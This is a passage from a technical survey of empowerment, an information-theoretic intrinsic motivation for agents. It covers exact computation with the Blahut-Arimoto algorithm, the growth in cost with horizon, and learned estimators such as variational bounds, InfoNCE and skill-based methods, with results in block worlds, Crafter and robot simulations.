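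What the agent built depended on its body. In a small world half full of earth, an agent that could climb one block at a time dug down and used the earth to build staircases. An agent that could fly did not need blocks to climb, and it cleared a shaft through the middle. An agent that could neither climb nor fly usually stayed where it was, because it could not have got out of a hole. Its empowerment estimate still included the positions below, because it could have dug down to them. Salge and colleagues mention an alternative measure that counts only the states from which the agent could return.

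In another world, a stream of lava separated the agent from a larger area. Touching the lava would have killed the agent, leaving it with no empowerment. The agent usually picked up a block, placed it over the stream and crossed, all within 50 turns. The program chose one action at a time without planning a bridge, and each action towards the bridge increased the number of positions the agent could reach within 15 steps. A one-step measure would have given the agent no reason to pick up the block, because carrying it opens up no new positions one step ahead.

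The horizon also affected how early the agents responded to danger. In a third world, lava spread from one corner, advancing once every five turns, so a 15-step horizon covered only three advances. At first the lava cut off few positions, and the agents largely ignored it as they moved to the middle and dug or placed blocks. They started to protect themselves only after their estimates began to fall, at around turn 10. Most often, an agent built a small island, sometimes just one block, where it could only stand. Others dug caves and sealed the entrance, or stopped the lava with dams and trenches. None of the agents died in about 50 runs.

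Sampling shortened the effective horizon further. With 12 actions, there are about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ sequences of 15 steps, and the program tried only 1,000 of them. If one random sequence in 10,000 leads to a certain position, the program has about a 10 per cent chance of finding it. The estimate therefore mostly counted positions that the agent could reach in many ways, which were usually closer. Salge and colleagues used a 15-step horizon throughout, so we can't tell whether looking further ahead would have produced more dams and fewer tiny islands.

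Unlike moving to a better position, building leaves a lasting change in the world. A second climbing agent could immediately use the staircase the first had built. A flying agent, however, generally had less empowerment in the climber's world than in one it had rebuilt for itself.

### The cost of naming objects and tools in advance

The agents in the block world had no built-in knowledge that a block could be a step, a bridge or a dam. Object empowerment requires more preparation, because a researcher has to list the objects, their possible states and the actions that belong to each tool. But it can distinguish a picker from a broom when a measure over the whole state can't.

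The list determines which effects count. If the tree is the only object on it, an axe's ability to wreck the fence as well does not raise the axe's value. Object empowerment also does not depend on which changes anyone wants. Rasheed and colleagues point out that a tool with a high value may not help with a particular task, since the states it can produce may not include the one the task requires.

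The restriction to one tool at a time also gives no credit for what tools can do only in combination. A mallet and chisel might split a stone together when neither can alone. Each would score zero for the stone, because the actions allowed for one tool exclude using the other. Adding a row for the pair would fix this, but someone would have to think of the pair first, and the number of possible combinations doubles with every extra tool.

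A fixed list of tools leaves out any tool that doesn't exist yet. In the survival game Crafter, for example, the agents that Ji and colleagues trained gathered materials and used a crafting table to make other tools. A fixed list is even harder to draw up for a language-model agent that can write its own software or ask a person for help.

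## Why exact calculation becomes infeasible

The open grid and the nine-cell room were easy to work out because every action had one certain result, so the calculation was only a count. When results are partly random, the exact method first builds a table with a row for every sequence of n actions and a column for every state, and fills it with the probability of ending in each state after each sequence. It then searches for the mix of sequences that carries the most information. The search is quite efficient, but the table soon becomes too large as n grows.

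### The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm

No general formula gives the best mix, so programs usually find it with an algorithm that Arimoto and Blahut published independently in 1972. It starts from any mix π that gives every sequence some probability, usually an equal share, and then alternates between two updates. Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, write them in this form, where a is a whole sequence and s′ is a final state:

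q(a|s′) = p(s′|a) π(a) / Σ p(s′|b) π(b), summed over all sequences b

new π(a) ∝ exp( Σ p(s′|a) ln q(a|s′) ), summed over all final states s′

The first update uses Bayes' rule to calculate, for each final state, how likely each sequence is to have led there. The second update gives more probability to sequences that are easy to identify from their final states, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

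Combining the two updates gives each sequence a score:

d(a) = Σ p(s′|a) log₂ [p(s′|a) / p(s′)],

where p(s′) is the probability of s′ under the current mix. The score is high when a sequence's results differ a lot from the average results. Each round multiplies π(a) by 2 to the power d(a) and rescales. The average score is the mutual information of the current mix, so it can't exceed the capacity, and the highest score can't be below the capacity.

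Jung and colleagues stop when the estimate changes by less than a chosen threshold from one round to the next. A small change doesn't prove that the estimate is close to the capacity, because the algorithm may be improving the estimate slowly. Pinto and Ribeiro (2026), in *Improved Capacity Upper Bounds for the Deletion Channel*, instead stop when no input's probability has grown by more than a factor of 2^ε in the latest round, which guarantees an error of at most ε bits.

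No such guarantee is possible for the best mix itself. Boche, Schaefer and Poor (2022), in *Algorithmic Computability and Approximability of Capacity-Achieving Input Distributions*, proved that no algorithm can compute it for every channel, even approximately. A small example suggests why. Suppose one action leads to state X and two others lead to state Y. It doesn't matter how probability is split between those two. But if one of them leads to X even very rarely, all of their probability should go to the other. A tiny change in the table can move half the total probability from one action to another, while the capacity stays at 1 bit.

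### A three-state example

Jung and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a world of three states and two actions, A and D. The following transition probabilities reproduce their results. In state 1, A keeps the agent there with probability 0.9 and moves it to state 2 with probability 0.1, while D moves it to state 2 with probability 0.8 and to state 3 with probability 0.2. In state 2, A keeps the agent there and D moves it to state 3, which it can never leave.

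For an agent that starts in state 1 and takes two actions, the algorithm gives these results:

| Sequence | Ends in state 1 | Ends in state 2 | Ends in state 3 | First score | Probability after one round | Probability in the best mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 81% | 19% | 0% | 1.40 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| AD | 0% | 72% | 28% | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0 |
| DA | 0% | 80% | 20% | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| DD | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.43 | 0.33 | 0.42 |

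With equal probabilities, the average score is 0.95 bits and the highest is 1.43, so the capacity must be between them. One round raises the information to 1.06 bits, and further rounds bring it to 1.12.

AD drops out because a mix of DA and DD gives the same results more predictably. If the agent chooses DA nine times in ten and DD otherwise, it has a 72 per cent chance of ending in state 2 and a 28 per cent chance of ending in state 3, the same as with AD. Replacing AD with this mix leaves the final state just as varied overall but makes it easier to predict from the sequence, which increases the information. Near the end of the calculation, each round cuts AD's probability by about 13 per cent, so it approaches zero without reaching it.

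Jung and colleagues compared equal probabilities with the best mix for horizons of up to five steps. Here are their results in bits:

| Horizon | State 1, equal | State 1, best mix | State 2, equal | State 2, best mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.77 | 0.78 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 steps | 0.95 | 1.12 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 3 steps | 0.86 | 1.07 | 0.54 | 1 |
| 4 steps | 0.67 | 1.04 | 0.34 | 1 |
| 5 steps | 0.47 | 1.02 | 0.20 | 1 |

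State 3 scores zero throughout. From state 2, the agent can stay there only by choosing A every time, so 31 of the 32 five-step sequences end in state 3. An agent that chooses evenly among the sequences nearly always ends up in state 3, so its information falls to 0.20 bits. The best mix gives half the probability to the sequence that stays in state 2 and half to the other 31 combined, so the result still shows that the agent has a choice.

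The same thing happens with one-step actions. In another example from Jung and colleagues, 99 of an agent's 100 actions lead to one state and the last leads to a different state. Choosing all 100 equally often gives about 0.08 bits, while the best mix gives 1 bit. They describe the maximum as giving redundant actions zero probability, but this isn't necessary when the actions have identical results. Starting from equal probabilities, the algorithm splits half the probability among the 99 actions, gives the other half to the last one, and also reaches 1 bit.

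### How the cost grows

An agent with k actions has kⁿ sequences of n actions. Exact calculation is manageable when k and n are small. Jung and colleagues calculated three-step empowerment for all 500 states of a taxi game with six actions, using 216 action sequences per state. Empowerment was higher near a waiting passenger, and near the destination once the passenger was in the taxi. A ten-step version would have needed about 60 million sequences per state.

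With 17 actions and ten steps, there are about 2 × 10¹² sequences for each starting state. If 1,000 final states are possible, the table has about 2 × 10¹⁵ entries. A computer that processed a billion entries per second would take 23 days to complete one round of the algorithm for one starting state.

The number of rounds is a much smaller problem. In *Revisit the Arimoto-Blahut algorithm*, Fasoulakis (2024) proved that for a small fixed error, it grows at most with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of inputs. But each round has to go through the whole table. Jung and colleagues' version for continuous states needs even more computation. It draws random results for each sequence and calculates how likely every other sequence was to produce them, so its running time grows with the square of the number of sequences.

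Pinto and Ribeiro studied a communication channel that deletes random bits from a string, so every possible string is a separate input. Earlier researchers had handled 2¹⁷ inputs in 2010 and 2²⁸ in 2023. Pinto and Ribeiro reached 2³¹, or about 2.1 billion, by using graphics processors and shortcuts specific to that channel. The agent with 17 actions has about 940 times as many ten-step action sequences as this channel had inputs.

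In a deterministic world, a program can avoid trying every sequence by keeping a list of the states it has reached and ignoring duplicates. On the open grid, five actions over ten steps give 9,765,625 sequences but only 221 final cells, and the program can find them all by trying 3,350 moves. This shortcut doesn't work when outcomes are random, because two sequences are then interchangeable only if they produce the same probability distribution over final states. An optimal mix never needs more sequences than there are final states, but the program still has to find out which sequences to use.

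There are far more closed-loop policies than action sequences. If the sensor has two possible readings after each action, a ten-step policy has to specify an action for 1,023 situations. With 17 actions, the number of policies has 1,259 digits. A program can avoid listing whole policies by storing a probability for each action after each possible history, but there are still about 2 × 10¹⁵ ten-step histories of actions and readings. In their 2013 survey, Salge and colleagues expected feedback to make little difference in most cases and to require much more computation, though it does make a difference in the Windy Bridge case.

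### Why neighbouring states don't help

Reinforcement-learning programs often plan far ahead without listing sequences of actions. Value iteration, the standard method, stores the total reward the agent can expect from each state. It repeatedly updates each state's number using the numbers for the states that can come next. The amount of computation then grows in proportion to the number of steps planned ahead.

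This method can't calculate empowerment over n steps, because the values of neighbouring states don't show how much their outcomes overlap. On the open grid, an agent can move to any of five cells, and from each of them it can reach 41 cells in four more steps. The total for five steps could be anywhere from 41, if the five sets of cells were identical, to 205, if they had no cells in common. The true number is 61, which the program can find only by keeping track of the cells themselves. Randomness adds another difficulty, because the agent has to fix its whole action sequence before it knows which neighbouring state it will reach, and the best mix of sequences for one neighbour may be a poor choice for another.

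*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* shows this problem in practice. Its small grid with two food sources has about 94,000 combinations of position, energy and belief, and each one needs its own run of the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm. The empowerment agent looked only five steps ahead because a ten-step horizon would have required too much computation. The agent that kept its future paths varied could use value iteration, so it effectively looked about 100 steps ahead, and its values settled after about 250 rounds of updates. The food sources were eight moves apart, so the second one was beyond the empowerment agent's horizon. That agent's tendency to stay near one source may therefore come from its short horizon rather than from empowerment itself.

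Leibfried and colleagues recover a recursion by replacing n-step empowerment with a sum of one-step information over time, giving less weight to later steps. They prove that repeated updates converge to a unique value for each state. But a sum of one-step values can be much larger than n-step empowerment, as in the open grid.

### Infinite values in continuous worlds

In continuous worlds, empowerment can be infinite, which is a different problem that a faster computer wouldn't solve. If an agent can choose any position on a line and a perfect sensor reports it, the agent's empowerment is infinite because a real number can have infinitely many digits. This is true even if the agent is restricted to a short stretch of the line, which still contains infinitely many positions.

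A simulation with a finite list of actions gives a finite empowerment value, but that value can still be meaningless. If five actions lead to positions a millionth of a millimetre apart, an exact calculation counts five distinct results and gives 2.32 bits. Jung and colleagues point out that deterministic simulations of continuous systems usually have this problem, so they add a small amount of Gaussian noise to make nearby results hard to distinguish.

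Noise is not enough by itself. If the agent can move as far as it likes, it can space its choices so widely that the noise never confuses them, and empowerment is infinite again. A finite value therefore requires a limit on the actions as well as noise or a limit on the sensor's resolution. The table shows how these choices affect the empowerment of an agent that moves a point along a line:

| Limit on the move | Sensor | Empowerment |
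|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 metre either way | Perfect | Infinite |
| Up to 1 metre either way | Rounds to the nearest centimetre | 7.65 bits |
| Up to 1 metre either way | Rounds to the nearest millimetre | 10.97 bits |
| Up to 10 metres either way | Rounds to the nearest centimetre | 10.97 bits |
| Up to 1 metre either way | Even noise of up to half a centimetre either way | 7.65 bits |
| Average squared move of at most 1 square metre | Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre | 6.64 bits |

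Making the sensor ten times finer adds as many bits as making the moves ten times longer. The last row uses the linear-Gaussian formula described earlier, and its value differs from the others even though it also involves a metre and a centimetre. One of these values is more correct than the others only if its limits match a real motor and a real sensor.

Rounding can also create false differences between states. Salge and colleagues give the example of an agent that moves along a line in steps of 0.2, while a program rounds its position to the nearest whole number. From 1.5, the agent can reach 1.3 or 1.7, which round to 1 and 2, so the choice between left and right gives it 1 bit of empowerment. From 1.0, it can reach 0.8 or 1.2, which both round to 1, so the same choice gives it 0 bits. This difference is real if the agent's sensor can report only whole numbers, but otherwise it comes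 entirely from the rounding. Noise avoids these sharp boundaries, but someone has to choose its size and shape.

Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, recommend reporting the resolution or noise model and using the same one for every system being compared. They also propose limiting the average energy that actions use and reporting how empowerment changes as that limit increases. Reporting empowerment at several limits seems better than giving a single figure, because changing the limit can reverse the ranking of two states, as it did for the pendulum.

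### Sampling and pruning

The simplest way to save time is to try only some of the sequences, as Salge and colleagues did in the block world. If the program has the exact results of each sequence it tries, leaving out the others can only lower the estimate, mostly by missing states that few sequences reach.

Sampling the results has the opposite effect. If a program tries each of four actions once on the slippery floor, where every action leads to a random neighbouring cell, each action appears to have one certain result. The estimate then averages 1.41 bits, when the true value is zero. Dividing continuous readings into very small bins causes the same error, because two results rarely fall in the same bin. A strict stopping rule doesn't remove this error. Song and colleagues run the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm until the value changes by less than a millionth of a bit, but they estimate the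 table itself from samples, so the error in the final value can be much larger.

A more selective method is "impoverished empowerment", which Anthony and colleagues proposed in 2011. As Salge and colleagues describe it, the program examines every sequence over a short horizon and keeps only those that contribute most to empowerment. It then repeats the search from the end of each one to build longer sequences. With five actions, a program that kept ten five-step sequences would examine 34,375 sequences to look ten steps ahead, instead of 9.8 million.

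If several sequences end in the same state, the program keeps only one of them. This is harmless when the sensor shows everything that matters later. But if the sensor doesn't show whether the agent is carrying a key, two sequences that end in the same cell look identical even when the agent picked up the key in only one of them. The program may then discard the sequence with the key and never find that the agent could open a door. Pruning can also leave a cluster of neighbouring end states, because without noise two adjacent cells count as much as two distant ones. Adding a little noise favours sequences that end further apart, since their results overlap less.

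None of these methods extends easily to a robot with many joints or an agent that sees through a camera. Ji and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that they knew of no earlier work that could maximise potential empowerment at scale in continuous worlds with many dimensions. The methods that work at that scale instead learn a set of skills and maximise effective empowerment.

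## Estimating empowerment with learned models

Calculating empowerment exactly requires the probability of every result of every action sequence. A learning agent usually has only examples of a starting state, the action it took and the state that followed. A neural network can learn from these examples to guess the action from the two states. If it guesses well, different actions have different results, and a short formula converts the quality of the guesses into bits.

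### Guessing the action from its result

The mutual information between an action and the next state can be written as an average:

I(A; S′|s) = E[log₂ p(a|s,s′) − log₂ p(a|s)].

E is the average over the actions the agent takes in state s and the states that follow. The agent's own policy gives p(a|s). The other probability, that the action was a given where the agent started and ended, is usually unknown, so researchers train a model q(a|s,s′) to approximate it. Belikov shows what the approximation costs by adding and subtracting log₂ q:

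I(A; S′|s) = E[log₂ q(a|s,s′) − log₂ p(a|s)] + E[log₂ p(a|s,s′) − log₂ q(a|s,s′)].

The last average is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative, so dropping it leaves a lower bound:

I(A; S′|s) ≥ E[log₂ q(a|s,s′) − log₂ p(a|s)].

Barber and Agakov published this variational bound in 2003. It equals the mutual information when the model's probabilities match the true ones. The mutual information is at most the state's empowerment, and equals it only if the agent uses the best mix of actions.

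The corner of the grid shows both gaps. An agent there takes each of its four actions a quarter of the time. If it moves, its new position shows which action it took. If it stays put, it is equally likely to have walked into either of two walls. A perfect model therefore scores 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 bits. If the model instead assigns 99 per cent probability to one wall and 1 per cent to the other whenever the agent stays put, its score falls to 0.34 bits, although the agent's behaviour hasn't changed. The corner's empowerment is 1.58 bits, so both scores are valid lower bounds, but the second is nearly useless.

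Training raises the probability that the model assigns to the action the agent took, which also raises the lower bound. The method does not require the transition probabilities. However, the bound is guaranteed to hold only for an average over fresh examples from the same policy. The estimate can exceed the true value if it is computed on training examples that the network has memorised.

One could instead train a model to predict the next state and use H(S′|s) − H(S′|A,s). Belikov considers this harder in most environments, because a given state can have many possible successors, while usually only a few actions could lead from one given state to another. In an open grid cell, for example, a model that predicts a single bell curve would centre it on the agent's current cell, even though the agent always moves to a different one.

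### The first neural estimator

*Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) used the bound to estimate five-step empowerment from images. A decoder network predicts the five actions in order from the starting and final images, and a source network generates action sequences. For a given decoder, the best source gives each sequence a probability that grows exponentially with the average of log q for that sequence. The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm updates its mix by the same rule, so the method is roughly that algorithm with networks in place of tables. A further output learns to predict the resulting value, so the program can later estimate a state's empowerment without repeating the search.

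The computation the networks need grows in proportion to the number of actions and the number of steps, whereas the computation for the exact method grows exponentially with the number of steps. Mohamed and Rezende checked their estimates against exact values in small worlds of up to 400 states. The maps of estimated and exact empowerment peaked in the same places, such as the centre of a room or the area near two doors. In a world with two rooms, the correlation was 1.00 and R² was 0.90. If R² measures direct agreement between the values, the estimates were somewhat off in scale or level but had nearly perfect relative sizes, which are all an agent needs to choose where to go.

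They also used the method in worlds too large for the exact calculation. In one, a key opened a door between two rooms. Estimated empowerment was highest around the key until the agent picked it up, and then near the door.

### Picking the true outcome from a list

A different approach avoids probabilities altogether. The program shows a network an input x, its true outcome y and some false outcomes taken from other examples. The network gives each candidate a score f(x,y), and training raises the true outcome's score relative to the others. This method is called InfoNCE, and with K candidates in total its estimate is

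I(X;Y) ≥ E[log₂ ( e^f(x,y) / ((1/K) Σ e^f(x,yⱼ)) )], summed over all K candidates.

Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* that this is a lower bound. The estimate also can't exceed log₂ K, because the true outcome's score is one of the terms in the sum, so the fraction inside the logarithm is at most K. With 256 candidates, the estimate is at most 8 bits.

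Dials of different sizes show what happens near the ceiling. The agent sets each dial at random and the sensor reads it perfectly. The last column gives the average estimate from a perfect scoring network:

| Positions on the dial | True information | Estimate with 256 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 bits | 3.96 bits |
| 1,024 | 10 bits | 7.76 bits |
| 1,048,576 | 20 bits | 8.00 bits |

The two larger dials differ by 10 bits, but their estimates differ by only 0.24 bits. *Skill-aware Mutual Information Optimisation for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this as the normal result of training, since a powerful network should reach roughly log K after a few rounds whenever the true information is larger. Poole and colleagues point out that a small batch can be enough to train the scoring network, but measuring a large value still takes a large batch. Measuring 20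 bits would take at least a million candidates.

Poole and colleagues found that estimators without this ceiling give results that vary a lot from sample to sample when the mutual information is large. They propose a family of bounds in between, with a parameter that raises the ceiling but makes the estimates vary more.

InfoNCE also needs false outcomes that are drawn independently from the overall distribution of outcomes. If they aren't independent, the result is neither a lower nor an upper bound, according to *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (2019). Agent data can easily break this condition because states from the same run tend to resemble each other.

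### False outcomes from the wrong starting state

The usual way to get false outcomes is to shuffle the real ones within a batch. For empowerment, this gives the wrong quantity. The question is whether an observer who already knows the starting state learns anything about the outcome from the action. If the false outcomes come from other starting states, the network can often reject them without looking at the action at all. Belikov shows that the estimate then approaches

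I(S,A; S′) = I(S; S′) + I(A; S′|S).

The extra term, I(S; S′), is the information that the starting state alone gives about the outcome. Suppose an agent starts in one of 16 cells, chosen at random, and can't leave or change anything. It always ends in the cell where it started, so the shuffled estimate approaches 4 bits even though the agent's empowerment is zero.

An agent rewarded with this quantity can settle in a few states where the next state is easy to predict. Belikov gives this as a reason not to use it. One remedy is to take the false outcomes from the same starting state, but this requires a simulator that can return to that state or a good model of what could have happened there.

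Song and colleagues subtract the extra term instead. They train one scoring function that sees the current observation and the action, and another that sees only the observation. Ideally, the scores approach

log [p(outcome | observation, action) / p(outcome)] and log [p(outcome | observation) / p(outcome)].

Subtracting one score from the other cancels p(outcome), and the average difference is the information due to the action. In the sealed cells, this would be 4 − 4 = 0 bits. But each learned score can also contain an error that depends on the observation or the action, and these errors vanish only with perfect training and an unlimited number of false outcomes. The difference is therefore not guaranteed to be a lower bound, even though each score is trained on one. Song and colleagues use this estimator for agents that read and write text.

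### Measuring a state by the skills it allows

Another way round the shuffling error is to change the input from an action to a skill. A program draws the skill's index z from the same distribution in every starting state, so the starting state says nothing about which skill comes next. The chain rule then gives

I(Z; S₀,S₊) = I(Z; S₀) + I(Z; S₊|S₀) = 0 + I(Z; S₊|S₀),

where S₊ is the state at a random later time. The program can now shuffle skills between examples without adding any false information.

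A state's empowerment can be measured by how many distinguishable skills the agent can carry out from it. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues turned this idea into a method called Skills Estimate Empowerment, which uses two policies. A skill policy carries out the skill the program draws, and a positioning policy moves the agent to states from which the skill policy works well.

In each episode, the positioning policy acts for the first 100 steps. The program then records the current state s₀, draws a skill and lets the skill policy act for the remaining steps. A classifier learns to identify the skill from s₀ and a later state. The delay is geometric, with an average of 20 steps in the game Crafter and 100 steps in the robot tests. The skill policy is rewarded when the classifier can recognise its skill, and the estimate for s₀ is the average of this reward over skills and over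 time:

V(s₀) = E[(1−γ) Σ γᵏ log₂ ( q(z|s₀,sₖ₊₁) / p(z) )], summed over k ≥ 0.

Because the classifier is a model of the same kind as q in the variational bound,

V(s₀) ≤ I(Z; S₊|s₀) ≤ E(s₀).

V(s₀) is less than the mutual information if the classifier is imperfect, and the mutual information is less than the empowerment if the agent hasn't learned the best set of skills. The program averages V over eight random skills and uses the result as the positioning policy's reward. In the final stage of training, the program calculates the reward by comparing each skill with 1,023 random ones, so a correctly calculated V can't exceed log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits.

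The agent has to practise its skills where the positioning policy takes it. When Ji and colleagues instead trained both policies from the original starting point, the agent learned useful skills there, but the positioning policy took it far from the centre of the arena and from the blocks.

### Results in Crafter and robot simulations

Ji and colleagues chose which variables the classifier could see in each test:

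| Test | Variables that count | Positioning policy | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in an arena | All 42, including joint angles | Walks to the central area | Spread out across the arena |
| Same robot and arena, with a ball | Position of the ball | Walks to the ball | Kick and dribble it in different directions |
| Gripper and three cubes | Positions of the cubes | Moves behind the cubes and stays there | Knock them in different directions |
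| Crafter | Inventory | Gathers materials and makes tools | Mine, build and make more tools |

Crafter gives the agent 17 possible actions and records 22 achievements, such as collecting wood and defeating an enemy. After 10⁹ steps, the agent consistently unlocked 7 or 8 achievements per run without any reward for them. The best earlier result Ji and colleagues found for an agent exploring without outside rewards was about 5.5 achievements with the same amount of training.

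The comparison isn't fully even, because the program also copied states and ran extra skills from them to train the classifier. This added 0.9 simulator steps for each step in the official count. Restricting the measure to the inventory also helped, since many achievements involve getting or making something that goes into it. The result is good evidence that the method can work in a large world, but the researchers supplied some knowledge of what matters there.

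In one recorded episode, the positioning policy collected wood, built a crafting table and made a wooden sword. From that point, different skills built a pickaxe, planted a tree, collected stone, built a furnace and defeated an enemy. Early in training, the agents also built shelters out of plants and crafting tables when enemies appeared. The recordings include selected examples from all five training runs, so the behaviour wasn't limited to one run, but they don't show how often it happened. An agent rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but not to make more complex things.

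Ji and colleagues compared their method with those of Mohamed and Rezende and of Zhao and colleagues, whose linear approximation appeared in the discussion of control theory. In the arena, the robot stayed almost stationary under both older methods and did not reliably reach the ball. When it did reach the ball under Zhao and colleagues' method, it kicked the ball into a corner, where it could do less with it. In the cube experiment, the gripper disturbed the cubes under both methods but did not stay near them.

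Ji and colleagues had to write much of the code for the two older methods, since no complete public version of either existed. On a simple pendulum and a ball in a box, their version of Zhao and colleagues' method found the right high-empowerment states, but their version of Mohamed and Rezende's did not. Their version of Mohamed and Rezende's method was also unstable in the larger tests, so the comparison is better evidence of how hard the method is to train than of how good its bound is.

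### High estimates without useful behaviour

The estimate rose during training in every version of the method that Ji and colleagues tried in the robot tests, including versions that learned little. In the standard method, the classifier's score depends on the difference between two encoded states. One version replaced this restricted scoring rule with a more flexible network. In the arena, this version gave higher estimates than the standard method, but the robot explored less. In the test with the ball, its skills moved the ball into 280 of the arena's 576 squares during training, compared with 539 for the standard method.

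A flexible classifier can recognise skills by tiny differences between states. If one skill bends a robot's knee slightly more than another, the classifier can tell them apart, and the policy earns a reward without moving the robot anywhere. In the robot tests, Ji and colleagues reduce this problem by adding random noise to the classifier's input states. They also judge the agents by separate measures, such as the distance to the ball.

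A less obvious problem comes from how they supply the classifier with enough examples. In the robot tests, the standard version treats states from the middle of a skill as starting states. By then the skill has already affected the state, so I(Z; S₀) is no longer zero and the shuffling error can return. A version that started fresh skills from copied states avoided this and matched the definition better. With all 42 variables, however, its classifier overfitted, and the robot hardly moved despite high estimates. In Crafter, by contrast, the fresh-skill version's estimates rose steadily, while the standard version's estimates collapsed even though its agents unlocked many achievements.

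### Learning from recorded data

Training skills this way requires the agent to try them out. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* instead uses recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. The transitions can come from any unknown policy, and they aren't labeled with the skill, if any, that the agent was carrying out.

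The method learns 50 skills together with a model of where each one leads. For skill z, let p(s₊|s,a) be the probability of finding the agent in state s₊ at a random later time, if it takes action a in state s and then follows z. This probability obeys the recursion mentioned in the discussion of horizons:

p(s₊|s,a) = (1−γ) × [1 if s₊ = s, otherwise 0] + γ E[p(s₊|s′)].

With probability 1−γ, the clock stops immediately and the agent is still in s. Otherwise, the agent moves to s′, and the model predicts from there where the agent will be when the clock stops. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's prediction for s to match the one this formula gives, using the model's current prediction for s′. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this a temporal-difference backup.

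Suppose one recording goes from A to B to C, and another goes from C to D to E, where the agent stays. No recording goes from A to E. With γ = 0.9, the model learns that an agent following this route is in E with probability 1 if it starts in E, 0.9 from D, 0.81 from C, 0.73 from B and 0.66 from A. The information passes back one transition at a time through C, which both recordings contain. Short recordings can therefore support estimates over long horizons, provided that they overlap or the network generalises well between similar states.

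The program can then calculate how distinguishable the skills' futures are and adjust the policy to make them more so. It also penalises actions that differ from those in the recordings, since the recordings don't show what untried actions would do. The empowerment estimate for a state is the information that the trained skills carry about the future. With 50 equally likely skills, it can't exceed log₂ 50, or 5.64 bits.

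The resulting maps mostly match intuition. In a maze, estimated empowerment was highest at junctions, low in dead ends, and collapsed at the entrance to a teleporter with a random exit. The estimate rose as a robot approached a ball and fell sharply when the robot kicked the ball away. It also fell while a gripper carried a cube through the air, because the gripper had to stay closed to hold the cube.

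Four adaptations of existing estimators produced worse maps. One gave its maximum value almost everywhere, another showed only rough trends, a third also failed, and the last gave practically unbounded values. The settings may have caused some of these failures. The third used InfoNCE with only eight candidates, so its estimates could not exceed 3 bits. No exact values were available for the continuous tests, so we can't tell from the maps whether the new method's figures are accurate.

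The scale of those figures is also open to some doubt, because changing the noise in the agent's actions by a factor of 1,000 hardly changed the average estimate. This may be because the model represents each future as a bell curve of fixed width in an encoded space, and that width also limits how finely the model can separate skills.

The estimates still helped with exploration. In nine combinations of task and recorded data, agents had to reach distant goals without reward along the way. Adding a bonus for passing through high-empowerment states improved average results over five training runs in five combinations and did not worsen them in the other four. Two of the five used data containing only short segments. The bonus depended on the highest empowerment anywhere along the agent's path, so leaving a high-empowerment state did not reduce it. The researchers tried three weights for the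 bonus in each combination and reported the best, which probably makes the gains look somewhat larger.

The penalty for departing from the recordings can distort the map. In one set of short recordings, the robot mostly dribbled the ball when near it. With a penalty ten times larger than usual, every learned skill dribbled there, and the map showed low empowerment exactly at the ball. The recordings contained too few examples of the other things the robot could do there, so an observer might wrongly conclude that it had little control over the ball.

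### Bits, central states and rewards

In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues work out what the skill-based value means when it is exact. Each way of acting from a state produces a probability distribution over later states. Choose one central distribution q that is as close as possible to all of these. The state's empowerment is the KL divergence between q and the distribution furthest from it:

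E(s) = min over q, max over reachable p, of KL(p‖q).

Empowerment is the radius of the set of futures the agent can reach, and every skill in the best set lies at this distance from the centre. In one small grid where a key gave access to extra areas, the agent that sought high empowerment fetched the key and then went to the middle of the enlarged area, as measured by what it could reach.

In discrete worlds, the value also measures, on a log scale, how much choosing the right skill reduces the number of attempts needed to reach a goal. Suppose eight skills each lead reliably to a different room. An agent that picks a skill at random each time needs eight attempts on average to reach a given room, while an agent that uses the right skill needs one. The difference is log₂ 8 − log₂ 1 = 3 bits.

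Ji and colleagues also connect empowerment to rewards that the agent learns about only after training. Each state in a discrete world gets an independent random reward from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance equal to the number of states. The agent then uses whichever of its skills has the highest average reward. They prove that its expected reward is at least about 0.35 per bit of information between its skills and later states. This bound is closer to the actual expected reward when the agent has a few skills that it controls well than when it has many.

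But more bits don't always mean more reward. Ji and colleagues give an example with two nearly perfect skills in one state and three less reliable skills in another. Here is a version with numbers, in which every final state has an independent random reward with a variance of 1:

| Skills available | Information | Expected reward of the best skill |
|---|---|---|
| Two, each always reaching its own target | 1 bit | 0.56 |
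| Three, each reaching its own target 85 per cent of the time and each other target 7.5 per cent of the time | 0.83 bits | 0.66 |

The state with less information offers more reward, because a third target gives the agent another chance of finding a high reward. The guarantee also requires rewards that don't favour particular states. If the rewards depend mostly on things the agent can't influence, the agent can gain almost nothing however much empowerment it has.

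In continuous worlds, the connection can fail even without such a bias. Ji and colleagues prove that a world can have any number of perfectly distinguishable skills whose results all lie arbitrarily close together. Empowerment can then grow without limit, while any reward that varies smoothly from place to place is almost the same for every skill. The robot that gains bits by bending its knee is a practical example of this problem.

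### Training signals and measurements

A lower bound on empowerment can be a good reward without being an accurate measurement. If an estimate is always 3 bits too low, an agent that maximises it still goes to the states where empowerment is highest. Poole and colleagues make a similar distinction in their survey of bounds, where they find that some are suitable for optimisation but not for estimation.

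To turn the classifier's score into a valid lower bound on empowerment, the program has to subtract a correction that depends on all the skills it might have drawn. The correction discourages exploration, so in Crafter, Ji and colleagues left it out at first and phased it in during training. Agents unlocked far fewer achievements when the correction was in place from the start. Without it, they unlocked more than nine, the best result in the study, but the final values were no longer lower bounds.

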